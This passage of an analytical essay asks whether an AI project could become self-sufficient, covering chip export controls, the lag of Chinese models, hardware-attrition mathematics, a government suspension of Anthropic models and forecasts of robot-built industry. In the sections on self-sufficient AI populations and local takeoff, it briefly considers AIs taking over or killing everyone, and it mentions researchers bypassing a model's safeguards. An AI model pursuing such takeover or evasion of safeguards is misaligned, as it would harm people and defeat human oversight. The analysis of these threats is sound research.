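The United States needed help from its allies because American companies make only some of the machines. The Netherlands had never let ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, sell one to China. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments also began requiring licences for some older lithography machines and other tools. In December 2024 the United States updated its export controls again to restrict high-bandwidth memory. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the update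 also added 140 organisations to a trade blacklist and offered exemptions to countries that adopted matching controls.

Chinese developers kept finding ways to get chips. The 2022 US rules covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made a version with slower data exchange that it could sell legally. The United States closed this loophole in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had some of these chips and used about 2,000 of them to train the model that made it famous.

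Some AI chips reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That year, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after chips it had made for that customer turned up in products from Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.

The United States has also loosened the rules at times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed the decision. On 8 December 2025 it said it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip it had approved for China. But since January 2026 it has attached conditions, including independent laboratory reviews and strict caps on shipments. Forkast reports that these conditions made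 the Chinese market commercially unworkable for Nvidia's most advanced products. Meanwhile, China's government had discouraged its companies from buying American chips. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 despite having permission, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese developers can still rent chips in other countries, though this is getting harder. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips*, 2026). The rule also restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to Chinese companies (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). It took effect three days later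 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), so its effects are not yet visible in any model. For most of the four years, China was short of the best chips but not completely cut off.

### Replacing the missing chips

Huawei has done the most to replace Nvidia in China. It designs AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes many of them. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns by exposing each layer several times on older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does from an equivalent process, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become finished Ascend processors, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

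Even so, SMIC could probably make a lot of processors. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that is relatively optimistic about Chinese production, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that went to Ascend, SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. (A die is the piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and some finished chips contain more than one.)

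China doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend dies. Forkast estimates that the roughly 13 million stacks of memory Huawei had procured set a theoretical ceiling of 1.6 million dies, and that actual production would be lower. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume in November 2026, although Huawei was already shipping its own brand of it without naming the manufacturer.

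Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That estimate includes chips made with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and with slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's because Nvidia can use better manufacturing processes.

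In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but acknowledged that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Designing a chip sooner doesn't help much when the company can't get enough memory or working dies.

EUV machines are the hardest thing for China to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive project in Shenzhen, which employed former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By 2030, other chipmakers would have been using EUV in large-scale production for more than ten years.

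This is fairly strong evidence for Hanson's view that supply chains are hard to copy. China has a government willing to spend heavily, a large electronics industry, and engineers who have worked for the companies it is trying to replace, but after four years it still depends on foreign memory and machines. However, the controls were designed to stop China from catching up, and a project that lost only its chip supplier might still be able to buy chipmaking tools.

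### How far behind the models are

Despite the shortage of chips, Chinese models have fallen much less far behind than Chinese chips have. Epoch AI combined scores from many tests and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, and American companies made every leading model in that period.

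In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had yet evaluated. It chose the nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them had private questions. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model about 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance.

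DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate differed mainly because it included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, and DeepSeek's model did worse on some of them. Developers can tune a model for the public benchmarks they know people will look at without making it equally good at everything else. CAISI's estimate is therefore more convincing, though as a US agency it also has some interest in showing that American models lead.

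The gap seems to have narrowed during 2026. Epoch AI found that from January the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a similar trend in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability. Recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in these tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

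Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the leading American models in one set of web-design coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

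British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The testers also asked each model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome. The best models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. These tests cover only one field, but they show that a model weeks behind on popular tests can be much further behind on difficult work.

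The estimated gap between Chinese and American models also depends on how analysts calculate it. Companies release models in bursts, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing the Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it gives a different answer from comparing it with the one just below, and fitting smooth lines through all the scores gives another. None of these methods includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

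A rival can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If the other leading companies sped up by the same amount, a rival that stayed eight months behind would now be about twice as far behind in ability as it was before.

### Getting more from fewer chips

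Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The gap between Chinese and American models is still small, possibly because scarcity led Chinese developers to write more efficient software.

The best example involves attention, which a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. In a text with 100,000 pieces, comparing every piece with every other takes about 10 billion comparisons. If the model first picks out the 2,000 most relevant pieces for each one, it needs only 200 million comparisons, plus the computation required to choose the pieces. Semiconductor analyst Brendan Burke told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that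 Chinese developers had reduced these calculations about tenfold because they couldn't simply use more chips, as American companies did at first.

Customers save money too. A company that tracks how businesses use AI told Osmonbekov that recent Chinese models handled around 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the cheapest similar American model and found that DeepSeek's cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, so DeepSeek has a modest cost advantage over small American models.

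The US government has another explanation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training their own models on the answers. The agencies said this had let DeepSeek understate its model's training cost, which it had put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company can invent a cheaper attention method and also train on a rival's answers.

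If the gap is small mostly because of efficient software, a project can make up for missing chips by itself. But if it is small mostly because of copying, the Chinese companies have replaced one outside input with another, and they would fall behind if American companies stopped selling access to their models. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much each contributes.

### Applying the evidence to a single company

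China's experience probably makes isolation look easier than it would be for one company. China produces about a sixth of the world's output and has its own foundries, memory makers and power stations. If TSMC, Nvidia and the cloud companies stopped dealing with Anthropic, it would have no supplier like Huawei to replace them.

The cutoff was also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists what has remained open to China, including some advanced chips under licence, chipmaking equipment, rented computing power, materials, staff training and open research. A project that lost all of these would be much worse off.

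Most importantly, Chinese developers have been following the leaders. A company that is eight months behind can read about methods that already work, hire people who have used them, and train on the answers of the leader's models. If it copies as fast as others invent, it can stay eight months behind for years. A project attempting a local takeoff would have to stay ahead without suppliers, and it would have nobody to copy. China's record is therefore poor evidence about how an isolated leader would do, although it is good evidence that suppliers can't easily stop a follower.

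Nobody knows how Chinese models would have done without the controls. If Chinese companies could have bought as many chips as they wanted, they might have caught up or taken the lead. They might also have stayed about seven months behind for other reasons, buying more chips but using them less efficiently.

### Endurance

Endurance is how long a project could keep running, and keep its position relative to the rest of the world, with no new supplies. Keeping its position is usually much harder than keeping running, because the rest of the world continues to grow.

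Suppose a project owns 100 units of computing power and suddenly can't buy any more, and 10% of its remaining chips fail each year. After three years it has 100 × 0.9³, or about 73 units, so it can still do most of what it did before. It takes about six and a half years to lose half its chips. But a rival that starts with 100 units and doubles its fleet every year has 800 after three years, about eleven times as many as the project.

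The failure rate is an assumption, though a reasonable one. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days caused by faults in the chips or their memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 8 or 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. The true loss is probably lower because technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the machine, but older chips may fail more often.

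Better software could make up for the missing chips. Suppose the isolated project triples its software efficiency every year, so that each chip does three times as much useful work. The table shows the result in effective units, which are chips multiplied by software efficiency.

| Year | Isolated project, same software | Rival, same software | Isolated project, software triples yearly | Rival, software triples yearly |
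|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 200 | 270 | 600 |
| 2 | 81 | 400 | 729 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 73 | 800 | 1,968 | 21,600 |

If only the isolated project improves its software, it ends with about 1,970 effective units, roughly two and a half times the rival's 800, without buying any chips. If both improve at the same rate, the rival reaches 21,600 and leads by eleven to one, the same ratio as if neither had improved. Software therefore helps an isolated project keep up with its rivals only if the project improves it faster than they do.

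How much faster depends on the rival's growth. Let the isolated project lose a fraction *d* of its chips each year and multiply its software efficiency by *a*. The rival multiplies its chips by *g* and its software efficiency by *b*. The isolated project holds its place if

*a*/*b* ≥ *g*/(1 − *d*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/0.9, about 2.2. If the rival triples its software efficiency every year, the isolated project has to multiply its own by almost 6.7. If the rival's fleet instead grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's total computing power has in recent years, the isolated project has to multiply its software efficiency by 11.

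A project that starts with *L* times as many chips as its rival can fall behind for a while before losing its lead. When their software improves at the same rate, its lead lasts

*t* = ln *L* / ln(*g*/(1 − *d*)) years.

If a project stopped receiving chips when it had five times as many as a rival that doubles its fleet every year, it would stay ahead for about two years. Against a rival that grows 3.3-fold a year, its lead would last about fifteen months. If it had only one and a half times as many chips as the slower-growing rival, its lead would last six months. The leading AI companies are close enough in size that any of them would probably lose its place within a year or so if its chip deliveries stopped completely, long before its machines wore out.

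An isolated project would have trouble improving its software faster than a well-supplied rival. The rival can run more experiments every year, read the same published research, and hire the isolated project's staff. The isolated project could still win if it had much better AI researchers and a software feedback loop that needed few additional chips. It might then need only a few months to build a lead that its rivals' new chips couldn't overcome.

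Chinese developers have not fallen behind the way the isolated project in the last two columns does, because they could still buy some chips and copy software. If the leaders' effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, a follower that stays eight months behind has about a fifth as much, and its computing power grows as fast as theirs. China's developers have therefore improved at roughly the leaders' pace. A truly isolated project could do that only by inventing better software much faster than everyone else.

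### When the government withdraws permission

A project can also lose the legal permission to offer its models to users, which no supplier sells. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either model. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

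The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day that it was complying. Because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working, and it still had its chips, electricity, staff and money. The company could have kept running for years without new chips, but losing legal permission took its best products offline within a day.

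The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because much weaker models could do the same things. Amazon supplies, invests in and competes with Anthropic, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Amazon wanted the government to withdraw the models.

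Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of security problems, and computing power for testing. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

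Anthropic lost little of its lead during the eighteen-day suspension, but a long suspension would have been more serious. Customers could have moved to OpenAI or Google, leaving Anthropic with less revenue to pay for its computing contracts. The ban on foreign employees could also have slowed its research if those employees relied on the new models for their work.

Making more of its own inputs would not have protected Anthropic. Even Birch, the imaginary research station that needs no deliveries, would have to obey the government of the country it was in. A company can prepare for a chip shortage by stockpiling spares or signing up more suppliers, but neither helps if a government withholds permission. It could move some work abroad, but the American rules on chip exports would still apply in many of the places where it might want to build.

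## Would automated factories make a project self-sufficient?

A company can do without human workers and still depend on other companies. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji, run by the robot maker FANUC since 2001, where robots assemble other robots around the clock. But FANUC has long bought precision gears for its robots' joints from another Japanese company, Nabtesco, and its robots could not assemble much without them. A remote farming village a thousand years ago, by contrast, made nearly everything it used, with people and animals doing all the work.

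### Operators and suppliers

Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed this difference in November 2008, in the comments under Hanson's reposted essay on autarky. Yudkowsky argued that automating one step brings little benefit while people still do the others, because the process can't run at full speed until the last person has gone. He also argued that the incentive to automate grows with the number of operations. For example, nobody could use a computer chip if a person had to watch over each transistor. A nanotechnology factory would also perform a gigantic number of operations, with nobody on the factory floor. Yudkowsky expected its operators to look after larger and larger systems, as system administrators do, until in at least some cases no operators were needed.

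Hanson agreed that automation would probably increase step by step, but he didn't think it had to make production local. Each group might automate the work it knew best and ship its products to the others. Ten companies could then make a robot together without employing anyone, but if one company stopped, the others would still have to stop too.

Yudkowsky replied by comparing manufacturing to computing. Specialised chips can do many tasks much faster than ordinary ones, and sending information costs almost nothing. Yet a typical computer in 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. He said this proved nothing, but he wondered whether Hanson was simply used to seeing parts move between factories. Hanson answered that both industries were old enough to be fairly well adapted to current conditions, and that nobody knew which way future conditions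 would push them.

Computing has since moved closer to what Hanson described. A phone now sends a difficult question to a data centre full of AI chips, partly because such chips cost too much to sit idle in a phone. The same reasoning applies to factories. Even if AI could run an EUV machine without operators, a company that needed the machine for one week a year would do better to buy chips from someone who used it all year.

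Automation weakens one reason for trade. People specialise partly because an occupation takes years to learn, whereas a company could make as many copies as it liked of an AI that had learned every occupation. But copper would still have to come from places with copper ore, and a big plant would still make most things more cheaply than a small one.

### A population of AIs without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that concerns only the need for human workers. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs might begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, print chips, build power stations and repair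 whatever broke.

In January 2026 Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The forecast depends on both what AI can do and whether companies use it. If robots could maintain the power grid but people still did the work, there might be too few robots to take over once the people were gone. Cotra expects any delay in adoption to be short, because AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to automate once it makes them faster or cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles will delay the industry by more than a couple of years. If a supplier moves slowly, an AI company can try to do that work itself.

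Cotra chose this milestone because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy itself. She added that AIs might take over the world before becoming self-sufficient, while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

The self-sufficiency milestone applies to all AIs and their industry together. Suppose AIs ran ASML's factories, TSMC's plants, and the mines and power stations that supply them. If every human died, the machines could keep running as long as the AIs at these companies kept supplying one another, even though no single company was self-sufficient. Conversely, a country with every necessary industry and a hundred million human workers could close its borders and keep growing, but its AIs would not survive the loss of those workers.

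Taking over slow suppliers, as Cotra describes, could make a single company self-sufficient, but the suppliers that are hardest to replace may not be slow. TSMC, for example, can use AI to run its own plants, which would increase its profit and let it keep its position.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three stages of automation for any sector. The first is adequacy, when machines can produce something with no people at all. A sector would have just reached adequacy if removing all its people cut output by 99% instead of 100%. Farming hasn't reached it, because tractors raise harvests enormously but still need people to drive or direct them. The second stage is parity, when losing the AIs would do more harm than losing the people. The third is supremacy, when output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess.

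Cotra applied these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chipmaking machines and power. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might have reached it without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. But her best guess was that today's agents would get stuck within weeks if all the human researchers left. She expected research to take about two years to go from adequacy to parity, and perhaps one more to reach supremacy. She expected the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's AIs need, so automating production would mainly require installing them in enough places and building enough robots.

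### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee thinks that last step will take much longer. In his debate with Cotra, his median estimate for self-sufficient AI was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee agreed on much of what self-sufficiency would require but disagreed about robots' bodies and how soon robots could do without people.

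Lee drew on years of reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but most places still don't have its robots. Lee suspected that repairs and the remaining human work left too little profit. He expected that going from a good prototype of a humanoid robot to hundreds of millions of reliable machines would take 10 to 20 years.

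He also doubted that today's prototypes were good enough. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Cotra suspected that robots' brains were a bigger problem than their bodies. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports this with good evidence that a capable mind can do a lot with a crude hand. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s.

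Durability is a stronger objection. Lee imagined a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Such a robot would save about $5,000 a week, so it would never pay for itself if it needed a $5,000 repair every week. Batteries are a smaller problem. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, runs for about 90 minutes before it has to recharge, according to the Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026). It would need almost seven charges to get through a ten-hour shift, but a company could buy spare batteries.

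Lee also wasn't sure that companies would profit from training AI on the unwritten know-how of chip plant workers, as Cotra expected. Replacing a plant's workers would save their salaries, but he doubted that the machines would run much faster. Cotra answered that most of the profit would come from building more plants, since TSMC can't keep up with demand. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he thought most of the routine work in chip plants was already automated, which leaves repairs that require rare knowledge.

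Cotra and Lee disagreed most clearly about how many people AI would still need. Cotra asked about an easier milestone, in which AIs direct unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything. Cotra found it plausible that millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain a large population of AIs. Lee expected it to take tens of millions of people, which is how many Cotra guesses today's AI needs. Lee thought robots might do 99% of many jobs, but somebody would have to be on site for the other 1%, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies a material.

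The people in Lee's example would live in many countries and work for many employers. If he is right, one company would have trouble employing them all, however good its robots were. If Cotra is right that the number is in the thousands, one company could easily employ them, but it would still have to own the mine or do business with its owner.

### How fast robots could build robots

An industrial explosion is a period in which machines build more machines and physical production grows faster than ever before. It would extend the feedback loop in AI software to factories. A company that controlled it could in principle make its own inputs instead of buying them.

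Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* bases its estimate of how fast automated industry would initially grow on American manufacturing, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of machinery and buildings it uses. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to copy themselves. The paper suggests that AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less, by running the factories better. Overall, it concludes more cautiously that robots would initially take a few years to double in number, rather than months or decades.

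Binder made a more detailed estimate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The method is easiest to follow in an economy that makes only one good. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials and requires *k* dollars of machines and buildings, of which a fraction *d* wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it can, it grows at a yearly rate of

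*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*.

If *a* is 0.4, *k* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, then *g* is 0.65 and output doubles in about 13 months. If people consume half of what would have gone into growth, doubling takes about 26 months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly an automated economy could double, covering about 400 industries and including the robots and chips needed to replace workers. The economy would double in 9 months if factories never stopped, and in 1.2 years if they ran at the highest rate they could sustain in a national emergency. With a moderate amount of consumption, these times rise to 1.2 and 2.2 years. The calculation assumes no new technology except what is needed to automate the work. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories are little use without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

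These speeds apply to an economy already set up to copy itself. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Readers raised two main objections. One was that advanced chips would delay everything, if not at once then after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long waits by building more capacity. But Binder acknowledged not having studied the problem in detail. The calculation allows an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, whereas TSMC takes three to five years to get a new plant to full output. A robot economy could avoid some of this delay by using older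 kinds of chips, which don't require EUV machines. If it doesn't, the objection seems right for at least the first few years.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others answered that factories can build for other factories and that governments might use the output in an arms race. Binder likewise expected competition to force countries and companies to reinvest. The argument from competition is reasonable when there are several strong competitors, but it gives less reason to expect maximum growth from a project that is already far ahead of everyone else.

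Economists disagree about the size of the effect mainly because they disagree about whether automation will be complete. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect the tasks machines do badly to restrain growth. Binder answers that if people had to keep doing one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. This works only if the workers can get to the task, and Lee doubted that they could in the case of the Chilean mine.

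Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. Each humanoid needs about six of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, so each type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any.

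Denain and Rivière then supposed that robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. They thought factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production reached 10 million in 2031 and doubled every year, the total number built would pass 100 million in 2034. That is early enough for Cotra's ten-year forecast, but only if good robots arrive very soon and everything afterwards goes well. Denain and Rivière assumed that people would run the factories and did not model robots building robots, which could speed up production later.

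### Keeping the robots to one company

The first company with capable robots might find it fairly easy to keep the robots' software secret, because it could run the AI in its own data centres and rent out the robots' labour without handing over the model. A reader commenting on Forethought's essay about outgrowing the world argued that leaks would become rare once AIs did the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets and human spies could not get hired. The reader thought that even a small country with a large enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo, which means the leader would still need to trade.

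The robots' bodies are harder to keep exclusive. In the Forethought essay, Davidson thought it unrealistic to stop foreign rivals from getting a robot and taking it apart. Rivals could also order parts from the same suppliers. Denain and Rivière found that robot makers and their suppliers increasingly sit close together in China, where a new factory can take as little as six to nine months, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. An American company with the best robot software might therefore have to wait for Chinese gears. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first. Some of the leader's gains would then go to its suppliers, as Hanson predicted.

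The company could refuse to sell its robots and use them only in its own factories. Davidson thought this would be easier for a company than for a country, because a company is better able to turn down trades that help its rivals. But the company would start small compared with the rest of the world. If the $1 trillion of capital in Davidson's example doubled every year, and rivals took two years to build equally good robots, the company would have only about 1% of the world's capital by then. Its rivals could start converting the other 99%. The government would also have strong security reasons to step in.

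Automation would probably do more to make countries self-sufficient than to make a single project self-sufficient. Binder points out that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base but too few people to run one. Robots would remove that limit, and a country that started two years before a similar rival could have four times the rival's output. It would still need to buy its first robots and chips from outside suppliers.

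A single project would have a better chance with a completely different technology. Cotra thinks AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Like Yudkowsky's nanofactory, these would replace both the workers and the suppliers. *The Industrial Explosion* cites fruit flies as evidence that physical things can copy themselves quickly, since two flies can become about 200 in eight days. But fruit flies can't follow instructions, and they need a supply of fruit. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop even with very smart AI. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently rule out it arriving much sooner.

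## Which numbers would show how self-sufficient a project is?

There seems to be no standard measure of how self-sufficient an AI project is. Several indices rate countries on "AI sovereignty", but *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes the term as underspecified. Some people use it to mean developing AI without any outside help, which the paper calls practically impossible, and others use it to mean a more limited kind of control.

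The indices differ just as much. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one from the Center for a New American Security that tracks more than 130 national AI initiatives. Of these, 59% are infrastructure projects, and Nvidia supplies the chips in 52% of them. A country could therefore start more initiatives and become more dependent on Nvidia at the same time. In *Visions of Sovereign AI*, Brause and Mulani rate 12 countries and blocs on how much control they have over six parts of the supply chain and how well they could withstand a shock. They call the United States and China fully sovereign. This is a much lower standard than complete self-sufficiency, since the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, and China still can't make EUV machines.

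*Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes rating countries by a weighted sum of four scores, including data and computing infrastructure. Because the scores are added, a strength in one area can hide a fatal weakness in another. With equal weights, a country with three perfect scores and no chips would get 75%, although it couldn't run any AI. The paper partly allows for this by making control over models depend on data and computing together.

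*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) comes closer to what a single company would need. It uses public sources to map a network of organisations, with arrows for the links between them. Measuring self-sufficiency would also require knowing how large each purchase is and how hard it would be to replace. Economists and engineers have developed ways to estimate both for countries, ordinary industries and factories that copy themselves.

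### Spending on outsiders

The simplest measure is the share of a project's costs that it pays to others:

outside share = payments to outsiders / total costs.

Anthropic's outside share of its combined staff and computing costs was 74% in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion of $12.1 billion). It would be reasonable to count staff as outsiders too, because they can leave for a rival, and the share would then be 100%. Either choice is fine as long as anyone comparing two projects treats staff the same way in both.

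This measure overstates how self-sufficient many projects are, because a project's own divisions also buy things from outsiders. If a project gets half its inputs from its own data-centre division and buys the other half from outsiders, it looks 50% self-sufficient. But if the division buys 60% of its own inputs from outsiders, then out of every $100 the project spends, $50 goes to outsiders directly and another $30 reaches them through the division. Only $20 stays inside, so the project is 20% self-sufficient.

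Divisions can also buy from each other in a loop. Suppose the data-centre division spends 60% of its budget on outsiders, 30% on its own staff, and 10% on AI services from the project's main laboratory. The laboratory's full outside share now depends on the division's, and the division's depends on the laboratory's:

laboratory = 0.5 + 0.5 × division

division = 0.6 + 0.1 × laboratory

Solving the two equations gives an outside share of about 84% for the laboratory. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out how to do this for any number of buyers and sellers at once:

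*m* = *d*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ = *d* + *dA* + *dA*² + …

Here *d* lists what each division pays outsiders directly per dollar of output, *A* records what the divisions buy from each other per dollar of output, and *I* is the identity matrix. The term *dA* adds the outside purchases of each division's internal suppliers, *dA*² adds those of the suppliers' suppliers, and so on. Multiplying *d* by (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, called the Leontief inverse, gives the sum of the infinite series.

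Economists have used this method to measure how much countries depend on one another. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) distinguishes a buyer's "face value" exposure, which counts only where its direct suppliers are, from its "look-through" exposure, which counts the whole supply chain. On a look-through basis, China supplied 5.1% of the American car industry's manufactured inputs in 2018, about four times the face-value figure. The difference arises because Chinese parts go into components that carmakers buy from other countries and from American firms.

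Counting the full supply chain makes less difference for the American economy as a whole. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018) found that about 8% of American spending went directly to imports in 2014. The share rose to 11.4% when they included the foreign work in goods made in the United States.

Calculating a project's full outside share requires accounts for each of its divisions, which companies rarely publish, and similar accounts for its suppliers. There are too many suppliers to trace individually. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study that found 856 direct suppliers to General Motors and estimated 18,000 more indirect ones. Leontief's method usually avoids tracing individual firms by grouping them into industries, but then it can't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI. The data also arrive late. The tables that Baldwin and colleagues used in 2023 ended in 2018,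 and a five-year delay would miss most of the growth of today's AI companies.

Even perfect accounts would show only how much an input costs, which is a poor measure of how badly a project needs it. Ajinomoto's insulating film is a tiny part of the cost of an AI chip, but a shortage of it could hold up production. American textile makers, by contrast, rely heavily on Chinese inputs, but Baldwin and colleagues point out that many other countries sell similar ones.

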